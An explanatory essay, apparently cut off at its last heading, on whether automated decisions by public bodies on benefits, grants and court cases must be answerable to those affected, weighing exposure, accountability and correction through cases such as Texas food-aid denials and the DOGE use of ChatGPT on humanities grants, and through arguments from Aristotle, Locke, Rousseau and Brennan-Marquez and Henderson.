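# Whether automated decisions in public institutions must be answerable to the people who bear their consequences

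## What the question asks

Public bodies use software to make or shape decisions such as who receives food aid, which benefit claims investigators reopen, and what evidence an official reads before ruling on a disability. The practice is spreading. According to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), US states that face penalties for errors in food-stamp payments are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications before paying benefits. An automated decision is one about a person that software makes, or settles in practice, with little or no human judgment in the individual case. The affected person is the one whose money, liberty, status or services the decision changes.

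According to an old argument, people who make decisions for a community should have to live with the consequences. Software cannot, because it has no income to lose and no court can fine or jail it. People disagree about whether this matters and, if it does, what a public institution owes those affected by its automated decisions.

Shortly before Christmas 2022, Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso, Texas, with his young daughter. He applied for food stamps, emergency cash and, for her, Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They qualified, but the state turned them down. Austin phoned repeatedly to ask why, but never reached anyone who could explain the refusal or take responsibility for it. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* recounts the case and reports that legal aid lawyers later found that the state's automated eligibility system,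 which the consulting firm Deloitte had built, was wrongly denying thousands of people.

Several parties contributed to the refusal of Austin's claim. The legislature set the conditions for aid, the agency chose to automate the check, Deloitte wrote the system, and a clerk or an online form recorded the facts about the family. Everyone involved could truthfully point to someone else's part in it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, treat automation as delegation. On their account, a person who hands a task to a machine keeps full responsibility for the outcome as long as the machine does what the person intended and the person understands what relying on it involves. Loi and Spielkamp think real organisations rarely meet these conditions, partly because so many people take part in the delegation. How far Texas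 fell short of them depends on how the software worked, which Austin had no means of finding out.

### How software reaches a result

The simplest automated decisions come from fixed rule programs. Programmers turn the conditions in a statute into a series of tests, which the program applies to a claimant's facts. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone with the code can trace a refusal to the line that produced it. But when a statute leaves a detail open, a programmer has to settle it. Suppose the law denies aid to households that earn more than $2,200 a month but does not say how to calculate monthly income, and a claimant earns $480 a week. If the program averages her pay over the year, her income is $2,080 a month and she qualifies. If it adds up the pay she receives each month, her income is $2,400 in a month with five paydays, and the program refuses her.

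A clear decision letter does not prove that the software followed the law. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) tested explanations of benefit decisions in CalFresh, California's food-aid programme. It used a language model to translate the statutory eligibility rules into formal logic, then checked by computer whether a given explanation was consistent with those rules. The check found breaches of the statute in explanations that looked reasonable or complete to a human reader.

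A statistical risk score is based on past cases rather than on the statute. Analysts take thousands of past claims with known outcomes and use a fitting procedure to work out how much weight each recorded trait should carry. In one common form, a starting value and the weights of a claimant's traits add up to a number *z*, and the score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is always between 0 and 1. If the starting value is −3, a recent change of address adds 1.2 and irregular earnings add 0.9, then a claimant with neither trait scores about 0.05 and a claimant with both scores about 0.29. If the model is well calibrated, about 29 of every 100 past claimants with both traits had an error in their claim, but the score doesn't show whether a new claimant's claim has one. Somebody also has to choose the score at which the agency acts, and that can't be settled by data alone because it depends on how many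 needless investigations are worth one discovered error.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is trialling a machine-learning model to pick claims for review in Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. It also cites research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which found that only 21% of reviews turn up a payment error, so about four in five people under review had a correct claim. That figure covers reviews in general and does not measure the new model's accuracy.

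A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, computes which words are likely to follow a given text and writes them out. The nearest thing to a rule is the instruction that the user types. In the best-documented example, from March 2025, two staff members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting unit, went through the research grants of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal funder of scholarship. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT a short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a "Yes" or "No" followed by an explanation, all in under 120 characters. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) found that Fox had not defined DEI for ChatGPT and did not know how it interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry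 got American cities to rewrite their building codes, with a one-sentence summary of the project and the tag "#DEI".

That output looks like a reasoned decision, but the explanation came after the verdict and had to fit it. It is not a record of how the model arrived at "Yes", whereas a line of code does record why a rule program refused a claim. Tests on social services give some further reason for caution. *Street-Level AI* (2025) had language models judge who should have priority for help. Without explicit information about risk the models were inconsistent, and they predicted caseworkers' actual allocations poorly. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reached a similar view of child welfare, where caseworkers decide through repeated discussion and set procedures that the models did not reproduce. Newer models may well be more consistent. Agreement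 with caseworkers is a weaker test than consistency, since caseworkers also make mistakes.

### Software that decides and software that advises

Agencies, including the British department, often answer worries about these programs by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. Novatio Solutions' announcement *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing* (2026) describes a language model that questions people who claim unemployment benefit and writes up summaries, timelines and legal points before human adjudicators rule. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* quotes an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who told a House subcommittee that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation".

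Veterans Affairs introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support in December 2021, and has increasingly used automation to gather veterans' records and summarise the medical evidence. An investigation by a newsroom at Arizona State University, published by KSL as *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, found that the department's own count of errors in collecting evidence rose from over 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to over 329,000 in fiscal year 2026. The department says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors. The count alone doesn't disprove this, because it also depends on the number of claims, and one subcommittee member blamed part of the department's trouble on cuts of 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025. Still, such a tool could settle a claim, because an examiner who carefully reads a summary that omits a crucial medical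 record can refuse the claim in good faith.

Whether the official could have reached a different result in this case is therefore a better test than whether a human signed the decision. The official needs enough information to disagree with the software and the authority to act on that disagreement. Loi and Spielkamp doubt that "fully automated" is a useful category. Some person always controls the automation, at least indirectly, and a risk score that only informs a criminal court may deserve more attention than a fully automatic translation of company news.

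In the NEH case, it took a lawsuit and sworn testimony to establish who had decided to terminate the grants. More than 1,400 termination letters went out over the name of Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He had asked the DOGE staff to spare grants with no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision", and they rejected his recommendation. The court called his signature a "fig leaf" and held that Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh had made the decisions. Ascher (2026), in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, reports that the government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, but that the court treated them as the government's own because DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion.

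### Exposure, accountability and the power to correct

To say that a decision must be answerable to the people who bear its consequences is to run together at least three demands.

Exposure is the condition of a decision-maker who could suffer the effects of the kind of decision they make. A benefits officer on a short contract, who may need the same benefit next year, is in that condition. Having a stake in the outcome is something else. Since January 2026 Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, has run a programme in six states in which contractors use AI to screen certain services that doctors order. The Contrarian reports that the contractors' pay comes out of the savings that their denials produce. They have money riding on the decisions, but nothing puts them in the patient's position. (A stricter relative of exposure, role-reversibility, requires that decider and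 judged person could have been in each other's place.)

The standard definition of accountability in the study of public administration comes from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. Consequences can include a fine, dismissal or a reputation ruined on television. They need only be possible, but without that possibility, Bovens argues, the actor is merely providing information. For the same reason, he does not count transparency as accountability. An agency that publishes its source code helps any future forum, but it is not accountable in Bovens's sense until a particular body can question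 it about the code.

This matters for software because software can be very transparent. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, accept that a well-designed system can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy and easier to inspect and contest. An agency can log its outputs, examine its logic and audit its performance. But they deny that any of this supplies a person or institution that bears responsibility and that someone can sanction, remove or overrule. Even a person who is willing to explain the decision may not be enough. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a public employee who ranks job applicants with software because her managers encourage it and she has no time to do otherwise. She gives her reasons truthfully when asked. But she has been poorly trained and does not know that the software is unsuitable for this post, so her reasons should satisfy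 nobody, and the managers who put her in that position owe the applicant no explanation.

Bovens's definition has a further gap for anyone in Austin's position, because the forum need not be the affected person. A Texas official could answer fully to the legislature even if no claimant ever got past the telephone loop.

The power to correct a decision is the power to change its result, and it is often separate from the power to question the decision. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and many audit chambers can expose mismanagement and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce them, whereas some other forums can block or amend a decision. Engin and colleagues make "revisability" a separate condition of legitimate authority, and they insist that a challenge must eventually reach a human who can bear responsibility. A second program that checks the first could change a result, but in their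 view it only adds a step to a process that must end with a person.

Exposure to a decision's consequences, accountability for it, and the possibility of reversing it can each exist without the other two. Jurors in a criminal trial are exposed because they are ordinary residents who could one day stand trial under the same law, but they owe nobody their reasons, and in the United States no court can overturn an acquittal. Suppose instead that a parliamentary committee questions a wealthy minister, who will never need to claim a benefit, about a year of wrongful refusals. The committee finds her explanation inadequate, and she resigns. She has been held accountable in Bovens's full sense, but if the deadline for reopening the claims has passed, every refusal stands. Or suppose a software vendor employs a reviewer abroad who can reverse any refusal. He could never claim the benefit himself,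 and nobody asks him for reasons or checks his work. A claimant whose case he happens to open gets the money but no explanation of what went wrong.

### An invented agency

A made-up case with invented figures helps separate these demands from the question of accuracy. Imagine a benefits agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year. Its staff get 5% of them wrong, and software that could replace the staff gets 2% wrong.

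On these numbers, the staff make 5,000 mistakes a year and the software makes 2,000. Anyone who thinks that only an exposed or accountable human should decide has to explain why keeping the staff is worth 3,000 more wrong decisions every year.

The totals don't show what causes the mistakes or who is harmed by them. If 100 officers handle 1,000 claims each, they average 50 mistakes each, for many different reasons. The software's 2,000 mistakes might all come from one cause, such as a bad rule about paydays. A single repair would then end them, but until someone finds the fault, the same kind of claimant is harmed every time.

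Correction can also change the ranking. The number of wrong decisions that remain in force is the number of mistakes multiplied by the share left uncorrected. If, again for illustration, appeals fix 70% of the staff's 5,000 mistakes, 1,500 remain. The software makes 2,000 mistakes, so it leaves fewer in force only if appeals fix more than 25% of them. If its claimants get stuck in a telephone loop like Austin's, the share fixed could be close to zero, and the more accurate system would leave about 500 more people with a wrong decision than the staff did.

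## Older arguments that those who decide should live under their decisions

The demand that those who decide should live under their decisions began as a claim about who should hold office. In *Politics*, around 350 BC, Aristotle defined a citizen as someone who takes part in governing and also obeys. He reported that in a city of equals, people thought it just for everyone to rule and obey by turns. A magistrate who held office one year would live under other magistrates' decisions the next.

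Aristotle also gave practical reasons for this. He thought people learn to rule free people by obeying, just as a future cavalry general learns by serving under one. He also compared rulers to a helmsman, who steers for the good of everyone aboard and benefits himself because he is aboard too. When citizens took turns ruling, each looked after the others' interests while in office and then relied on his successor to do the same for him. Aristotle complained that men in his own day wanted to stay in office permanently for the money they could make from it.

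Aristotle limited who counted as equal. He accepted slavery, and he thought the best state would not admit labourers to citizenship. He also thought that if one person's virtue and political ability were beyond comparison with everyone else's, it would be absurd to make him take turns ruling, and the others should gladly obey him. His argument for taking turns therefore holds only among people who are roughly equal.

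In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke applied the idea to lawmakers. He worried that people who both make and enforce the laws will exempt themselves and shape the law to their private advantage. His remedy, in section 143, is an assembly that passes laws and then disperses, so that its members go home as subjects of the laws they have made. He called this "a new and near tie upon them" to legislate for the public good. In section 138, he argued that citizens have little to fear for their property from an assembly whose members change and return to ordinary life, but that a monarch or a permanent assembly will come to see its own interest as separate from the community's and take what it likes. Locke also insisted that no one is exempt from the law, but he didn't rely on that principle alone to restrain legislators.

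In *The Social Contract* (1762), Rousseau argued that a law must come from all and apply to all. He thought self-interest would then make laws fair. Each voter takes "each citizen" to mean himself, so by voting for his own good he votes for everyone's, and nobody wants to impose a burden that he will have to carry. But Rousseau confined this argument to general rules. When the people judge a particular person, they no longer share that person's position, so self-interest no longer makes their decision fair. He wrote that when the Athenian assembly gave honours and penalties to individuals, it was acting as a magistrate and no longer as a sovereign.

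This restriction matters a lot for someone like Robert Austin, the Texas father whose food stamp claim the state wrongly refused. Rousseau's reasoning covers the legislators who set the conditions for aid, but not whoever applied those conditions to Austin's family. Even for legislators it has a gap, because Rousseau allowed a law to create classes of citizens and set the qualifications for each, as long as it named nobody. Rules about food aid are general in that sense. They would apply to a rich senator if she lost all her money, but she has little reason to expect that to happen.

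*Federalist No. 57* (1788), which Ballotpedia attributes to either James Madison or Alexander Hamilton, answers the charge that the proposed US House of Representatives would sacrifice the many to the few. One of the writer's five replies was that members could pass no law without "full operation on themselves and their friends". He thought this one of the strongest bonds between rulers and people, because it gives them common interests and sympathy for each other. He argued that the House would be kept from exempting itself by the constitutional system, the nature of just laws and, above all, a public that wouldn't tolerate it. Keeping lawmakers subject to their own laws therefore depends on people outside the legislature. He also relied on frequent elections, a form of accountability that works differently, since a representative can lose her seat over a law that never affects her.

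### Skin in the game

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) turned this tradition into the single rule that anyone whose action could harm others, even with a small probability, must stand to suffer some damage too. They were mainly concerned with rare disasters that don't appear in past records.

Suppose a fund manager's strategy has a 95% chance each year of gaining $1 million and a 5% chance of losing $30 million. On average it loses $550,000 a year. If the manager takes 10% of the gains and pays none of the losses, he can expect to make $95,000 a year. If he also had to pay 10% of the losses, he would expect to lose $55,000 a year and would have good reason to stop. His clients can't easily detect the problem from his results, because there is about a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a loss.

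Taleb and Sandis admire a law in Hammurabi's code, about 3,800 years old, that punished a builder with death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows where he cut corners in the foundations, but an inspector may never find out. They add that exposure to the consequences works as a filter as well as a deterrent. A bad driver eventually crashes and stops endangering other people. An unskilled forecaster goes bankrupt if he bets his own money, but he can be wrong for years if he only publishes his forecasts.

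The damage a decision-maker suffers need not be of the same kind as the harm he causes. Taleb and Sandis cite the Talmud's discussion of how "eye for eye" applies to a blind man who injures someone's sight. A literal reading would let him off, so the law has to allow a substitute such as money. Skin in the game therefore includes accountability as well as exposure. A cook who eats his own food is exposed to his own cooking, while Hammurabi's builder may never sleep in the house and fears only the punishment. Taleb and Sandis also accept conditional exposure, and say that the maker of a cancer drug should take it if he gets cancer.

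Taleb and Sandis call skin in the game necessary but perhaps not sufficient. In a footnote they acknowledge research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk because of it. Exposure can't deter people who don't see the danger. "Necessary" may also be too strong, because Taleb and Sandis recommend an alternative where nobody can enforce skin in the game, which is to change the system so that mistakes do less damage. For government they favour small local units, in which officials feel shame in front of the people they have harmed. "Spreadsheets do not make people feel shame", they write. They also endorse the campaigner Ralph Nader's proposal that those who vote for war should subject themselves or their families to the draft. Researchers have since studied whether such exposure changes votes.

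### Who should have a say

All these writers want the people who decide to be among those who live with the decision. The all-affected-interests principle is the converse demand, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Neither demand implies the other. If twelve residents set the rules for a whole town, all twelve live under the rules, but most of the town has had no say. If the whole town votes alongside a larger number of outsiders whom the rules will never affect, everyone affected has a say, but most of the voters won't live under the rules.

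The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), pointed out that whom a decision affects depends on what the voters choose, which depends on who votes, so the actual effects can't settle who should vote. He concluded that the all-affected principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything. A rival view, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to the people whom a law binds. This keeps the electorate manageable, but it excludes villagers who live just across the border from a factory and drink the water it pollutes, because they aren't subject to the laws that permit the pollution.

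Rules on food aid bind applicants, but the rules also affect applicants' children, the shops where applicants spend the aid and the taxpayers who fund it. A vote that included all of these people would satisfy Goodin's principle, but most of the voters might have no experience of the programme and no prospect of needing it.

### Four grounds, and whether a machine could meet them

The arguments that those who decide should live under their decisions rest on four grounds: incentive, knowledge, restraint and equal standing. Software does better on some of these than on others.

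The argument from incentive is that people take more care when their own mistakes can hurt them. If so, officials exposed to the consequences of their decisions should make fewer careless errors than protected officials in the same job, and the worst of them should drop out over time. Software has no fear, but it doesn't get tired either, and designers can get much of the same effect by other means. When they fit a statistical model, they can set a numerical penalty for each type of error, and the fitting procedure searches for weights that make the total penalty small. An agency can also test a program and withdraw it if it does badly, which filters out bad deciders without anyone having to suffer. For frequent errors that somebody checks, this may well work better than fear. It works less well for rare disasters, because a program can run for ten years without a failure and still be dangerous.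 Somebody has to judge how much testing is enough, and a person who will lose nothing if the program fails has a reason to stop early, so exposure is still useful for whoever approves the software.

Aristotle's cavalry general illustrates the argument from knowledge. Someone who has lived under a rule knows things that its author may not, such as how hard it is to get a letter from a former employer within ten days. Former claimants would probably write more workable rules, but their advantage should shrink as other officials learn the same facts. Software can draw on the records of far more claimants than any official will meet, though people who gave up before applying may not appear in them. Elsewhere in the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that the person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and that the guest judges a feast better than the cook. This suggests that the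 builder can learn what he needs from the people who live in the house without moving in himself. Software could likewise satisfy the argument from knowledge without bearing the consequences of its decisions, if claimants tested it and somebody fixed the faults they reported.

One older argument is that living under their own decisions restrains rulers from abusing power. Locke and *Federalist No. 57* both argue that lawmakers who must obey their own laws will make them less oppressive and write fewer exemptions for themselves. The people who choose software and its instructions also have interests, even though a rule program or a risk score has no property to protect and no friends to favour. ChatGPT gained nothing when the US government cancelled grants in the humanities, but two DOGE staff members had chosen the question it answered. Replacing officials with software could even give such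 people more power, since fewer subordinates might refuse an order. Whoever controls the software therefore has to live under its decisions, as Locke expected of lawmakers, and good design can't create that obligation.

The argument from equal standing is that among equals, nobody should always give the orders while others always obey. It doesn't depend on results, so it predicts no difference in error rates, and it implies that even a wise and kindly permanent ruler would wrong his subjects. A machine can never take its turn as a claimant, however well it is designed. How much this matters depends on whether the machine is a ruler or a tool. Aristotle wanted good laws to be supreme and officials to settle only what the laws could not determine precisely. A program that only applies the tests in a statute resembles the law in this scheme, and the people under it are obeying rules that their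 fellow citizens made. But if the program settles something the statute left open, such as how to calculate monthly income, it is doing an official's work, and by this argument that work belongs to someone who also takes a turn at obeying. If the gap is so large that filling it amounts to lawmaking, Locke would also object, because he held that a legislature cannot hand its lawmaking power to anyone else when the people gave it only to the legislators they chose.

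Aristotle's exception for the person whom everyone should gladly obey requires incomparable virtue and political ability. A lower error rate on benefit claims falls well short of that, so defenders of very accurate software cannot rely on the exception.

### Judging one's own cause

Exposure also seems to conflict with the rule that no one may judge their own cause. Aristotle wrote that most people are bad judges in their own case, and noted that sick doctors call in other doctors because their own feelings might affect their judgement. Locke held that civil society exists partly to stop people from judging their own disputes. A judge who owns shares in a company should withdraw from its case, and nobody supposes that the risk of losing money with the company would make her a better judge of it. It is hard to see why a stake in the outcome should make a legislator any fitter to decide.

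The usual reply distinguishes exposure to a rule from a stake in a particular case. A judge who drives to work lives under the speed limit and may try speeding cases, but she may not try her own or her son's. As a driver she dislikes fines, and as a pedestrian she wants slower cars. She doesn't know which will matter more to her next year, but she knows which ruling she wants in her son's case. John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" is the extreme case of this uncertainty, in which people choose principles for a society without knowing their place in it. The distinction fits Rousseau's view that fairness vanishes once the question concerns a particular person, and Locke's assembly, whose members disperse and later live under the law in circumstances they can't fully foresee.

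This is enough for ordinary trials, but it fails when a general rule affects people unequally and the lawmakers already know how it will affect them. Madison, in *Federalist Papers #10 and #51*, described legislators as "advocates and parties to the causes which they determine", and his hardest example was taxation. He wrote in 1787 that dividing a tax among different kinds of property seems to require "the most exact impartiality", yet perhaps no other law tempts a majority so much to be unjust, because the majority keeps every shilling it shifts onto the minority.

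Asking legislators who have a stake in the outcome to withdraw doesn't help. Suppose a council of 60 homeowners and 40 tenants is voting on whether to move part of a tax from houses to rents. If the homeowners withdraw because they would gain from the change, the decision passes to the tenants, who would lose from it. If everybody withdraws, it passes to outsiders, who are impartial but will never pay the tax. That also fails Locke's requirement that taxpayers consent through their own representatives.

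Benefit rules raise the same problem less visibly. Suppose a payment goes to 10% of residents, is worth $6,000 to each of them and costs every resident $500 in tax. Residents gain $100 each on average. A legislator with a 1% chance of ever needing the payment can expect only $60 from it, so she loses $440 after tax, even though the law applies to her as it does to everyone else. A legislator who is certain to claim gains $5,500 and might vote for a wasteful version of the scheme. Self-interest leads legislators towards the result that is best on average only if their own risks resemble those of the population, and a law's general wording can't ensure that.

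A stake is sometimes hard to classify as general or personal. A town council might tax all lakeside houses when there are only twelve and a councillor owns one. The tax applies to no one by name, so it passes Rousseau's test for a law, but most people would want that councillor to stay out of the vote. Courts face the same difficulty when a ruling in one case sets the rule for later ones. A judge unconnected to either side in a dispute about taxing public pensions may still expect to draw such a pension herself. If the dispute were about judges' salaries, every judge would have a stake, and if they all withdrew, no court could hear it.

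Madison did not expect to find disinterested legislators, since "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He wanted to control the effects of self-interest through a large republic, with so many competing groups that no single one could easily form a majority and oppress the rest. That protects a minority only as long as the other groups have no common motive to act against it. People who depend on a small benefit programme may lack this protection, because nearly everyone else would pay lower taxes if the programme were cut.

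The conflict with impartiality weakens the argument from incentive more than the other three. A former claimant can bring her knowledge of the system to a case in which she has nothing to gain. Equal standing requires only that an official live under the same rules as everyone else, not that she have a claim pending. Restraint comes from legislators knowing that they will later be ordinary subjects, which need not bias them, at least while they can't predict how the law will treat them. The incentive argument relies on a personal stake, and a bigger stake gives an official more reason both to study a case carefully and to decide it in her own favour.

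## The argument that a judge must be someone who could be judged

If equals should take turns ruling and obeying, a machine that only rules should not be a judge, however good its rulings are. The American law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) develop this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They imagine the year 2049, when machines decide cases more accurately and consistently than people do, and argue that humans should still make some of the decisions.

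The scenario is closer to reality than it was in 2019. The Nation (2026) reports that Argentina has used ChatGPT to draft legal rulings, and that the Chinese government claims AI adjudicates millions of cases there each year, including financial and product-liability disputes. It is unclear from that claim how much a human judge did in each case.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson grant that machines are superior because they distrust the usual defence of human judges, which is that people catch mistakes, some of them disastrous, that machines miss. They accept that this is true today but expect the defence to "wear thin as technology evolves". A defence based on results holds only as long as the results favour humans. Simon (2026), in *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, defends human judges in the more common way, by what their discretion produces, such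 as law that develops over time, equitable solutions to practical problems, and the public acceptance that depends on them. A good enough machine might one day match some of these benefits. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want a reason for keeping human judges that would hold even if a machine matched them all.

The concession means that a defender of the hypothetical benefits agency's more error-prone staff can no longer reply that the software will probably perform worse than promised. She has to explain what is wrong with a correct decision when a machine makes it.

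### Four premises

The case for role-reversibility has four premises:

1. In a democracy, people must impose on themselves the rules they live under.
2. Applying a rule to someone is as much an act of self-rule as making the rule.
3. People impose a decision on themselves only if the one who decides and the one who is judged could have traded places.
4. A machine cannot trade places with a person it judges.

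It follows that a machine's judgement of a person is never self-rule, even when the judgement is correct. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises.

Rousseau's argument that people should make their own laws did not extend to judgements of particular people, because voters no longer share the position of the person being judged. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson extend the idea of self-rule to the courts. They argue that a judge does share something with the defendant, because the judge could be a defendant in another case.

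To explain why this matters, they imagine what each side should be able to say. The judge should be able to say that the decision reflects limits "that we have decided to impose on ourselves", and that in this case they happen to apply to someone else. The defendant should be able to say that the process is "one that we exercise ourselves", and that someone else happens to be carrying it out this time.

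Suppose a court fines a woman for claiming unemployment benefit while she had a job. If the judge is a fellow citizen, the judge can truthfully say, "I am one of the people who bound themselves to this law, and luck kept me out of the dock." The woman can truthfully say that she might have been the one judging. If a machine fines her, a programmer could make it print the judge's statement, but the statement would be false, because the machine was never one of those people and luck isn't what kept it out of the dock. The woman's statement would also be false. Her fellow citizens bought the machine and approved its use, but none of them is doing the judging, so she couldn't have been doing it either.

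The monologues concern the standing of two people towards each other, and nothing in them depends on what the judge feels. Elsewhere, though, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson make a psychological claim. They write that role-reversibility gives judgement a "there but for the grace of god" quality, which deciders need if they are to take the process seriously and respect its gravity for the people affected. Researchers can test that claim. If judges who could never be defendants turned out to take their cases just as seriously, the psychological argument would fail, but the argument about standing would be unaffected. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say that role-reversibility has intrinsic value even if it makes decisions no more accurate, so their case has to depend mainly on the argument about standing.

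The law professor Frank Pasquale, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2019, argued that public bodies owe people a hearing before someone who can grasp "on a visceral level" what prison is like, or the need that follows when benefits stop. This attractive idea is a different requirement from role-reversibility. An official who has never been poor but could still lose her job and savings satisfies role-reversibility without any visceral knowledge of poverty, while a former claimant who has since made a fortune has that knowledge but is unlikely to need the benefit again. Pasquale's version is also open to the objection that a machine trained on enough testimony might come to represent such suffering better than a sheltered judge can. That objection doesn't apply to role-reversibility, because no amount of understanding would make the machine able to stand trial itself.

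### Monarchs, castes and fair terms

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson compare machine judges with monarchs and castes. A king may judge his subjects well, and a hereditary caste of judges might convict fewer innocent people than a jury does. But the king and the caste would still be judging people who could never take their place. Pasquale adds that enthusiasm for automatic judgements of guilt or "trustworthiness" is among the strongest in authoritarian legal systems, and he connects this with the way those systems place the authorities above the people they judge.

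Kings are also objectionable because they can use the courts to protect themselves and their friends, but this objection doesn't apply to machines. The comparison is therefore clearest with a king who never does this and whose rulings are always sound. Anyone who thinks such a king still wrongs his subjects has a reason to object to the machine as well. Someone who would happily live under him will probably accept the machine too, and nothing else in the argument is likely to change her mind.

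Brennan-Marquez and Henderson turn to John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon for philosophical support. Rawls held that free and equal citizens owe each other terms of cooperation that each could reasonably accept, whatever their place in society. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. Both make fairness a matter of what people can justify to one another, and a judge who would refuse to undergo her own procedure can't justify it to the defendant.

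Rawls and Scanlon give the argument less support than it needs. Rawls's veil of ignorance is an exercise in imagination, which a billionaire can perform without any risk of becoming poor. A machine could arguably do something similar if its designers told it to prefer the sentencing rule that a person would choose without knowing whether she would be the victim, the offender or a taxpayer. A defendant might then have no reasonable ground to reject the rule. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson require the judge to be actually vulnerable, not just to imagine trading places. Rawls and Scanlon help explain why someone might care about that vulnerability, but one can accept everything they say about fairness and still deny that a judge needs it.

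### The jury

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the criminal jury as their model. They argue that role-reversibility explains some of the jury's central features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim that anyone designed juries for that purpose.

The argument explains features of the jury that look odd if accuracy is all that matters. Courts summon jurors more or less at random, give them a single case and send them home, whereas an agency that wanted the most accurate verdicts would hire people with a talent for weighing evidence, train them and keep them for decades. A juror could later be tried by another jury, and a defendant she acquitted could serve on it.

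Brennan-Marquez and Henderson value juries because jurors respond to the task of judging "as humans, not as officials". They allow that jurors may also have the folk wisdom they are known for, usually understood as a surer sense of right and wrong than officials have, but their argument does not depend on it. Even when a jury reaches the verdict that a judge alone would have reached, they argue, it has made the legal system recognise the burden that judgement places on people, and has made the trial a democratic act.

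Real juries fall short of the model because some people can be tried by a jury but can't serve on one. US federal law bars non-citizens from juries, along with people with felony convictions whose civil rights haven't been restored. People who have been through a trial and a prison term, and who know best what a verdict leads to, often can't be jurors.

Most defendants never meet a jury. In 2012 the US Supreme Court reported that guilty pleas accounted for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions. In a plea bargain the prosecutor offers a lighter charge or sentence and the defendant gives up the trial, so the prosecutor, a career official, has the most influence over the outcome. Judges usually pass sentence, and their role is less easily reversed with the defendant's than a juror's is. The criminal law binds a judge like anyone else, but she may serve for thirty years and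 meet defendants every working day without having much in common with them.

These shortcomings show that the word "could" is ambiguous. Suppose that the police search one in five adults each year in one district and one in five hundred in another. A jury from the second district tries a man from the first for possessing drugs. The jurors are subject to the same drug law, so legally the roles could be reversed. But a juror who keeps drugs at home runs perhaps a hundredth of the defendant's risk that the police will find them. If legal liability is enough, nearly every human judge in a democracy qualifies, and the requirement excludes little besides machines. Requiring a real risk would also exclude many of the people who now make such decisions.

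### Setting the values and leaving the rest to machines

Many people would object that self-rule concerns the choice of goals. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, two scholars of administrative law, have argued along these lines that agencies can use machine learning without surrendering democratic control, since human officials still choose the algorithm's objective. Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, later argued that responsible use of machine learning might serve expert decision-making and democratic accountability better than present practice does. On this view, a legislature decides what counts as need and how to weigh a wrongful refusal against a wrongful payment. Finding the claimants who meet the standard is then technical work, and voters have no more reason to want a fellow citizen to do it than to want one to check the arithmetic.

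Brennan-Marquez and Henderson reply that applying the rule is part of governing. They write that citizens in a democracy are collectively responsible for judgement and do not stand outside it, "responding, in awe or trepidation, to the proclamations of an oracle". On this view, a people that made its own laws but left a machine to decide what they meant for each person would only partly govern itself.

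The reply is strongest where a law leaves something open. Suppose a statute stops a claimant's benefit if she misses an interview "without good cause", and a woman misses hers because her mother's carer didn't turn up. No legislator considered her case, so whoever decides it also decides, in a small way, what the community expects of people who look after their parents. A model trained on thousands of past rulings might predict very well what an average official would say, but its designers would have had to assume that the average of past rulings is the right standard, and nobody voted on that. Choosing an objective in advance doesn't settle the matter either, because the objective is "good cause" and people disagree about what that includes.

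The reply is much weaker where a rule leaves nothing to decide. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could say that their concern is judgement, and that adding up twelve payslips isn't judgement. That seems right, but it narrows their premise to the claim that applying a rule is an act of self-rule only to the extent that the rule leaves something to decide. An agency could then automate more of its work without violating the premise by writing more detailed rules.

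Detailed rules have a drawback too. In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Re and Solow-Niederman distinguish "codified justice" from "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgement. They predict that AI adjudication will both encourage and benefit from a shift towards codified justice. If they are right, the amount of judgement a legal system requires isn't fixed. Legislators who want to save money by automating may replace "good cause" in the statute with a list of accepted excuses, which may not include a carer's failure to arrive. Separating the setting of values from their application would then have changed the values themselves.

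### What the argument leaves open

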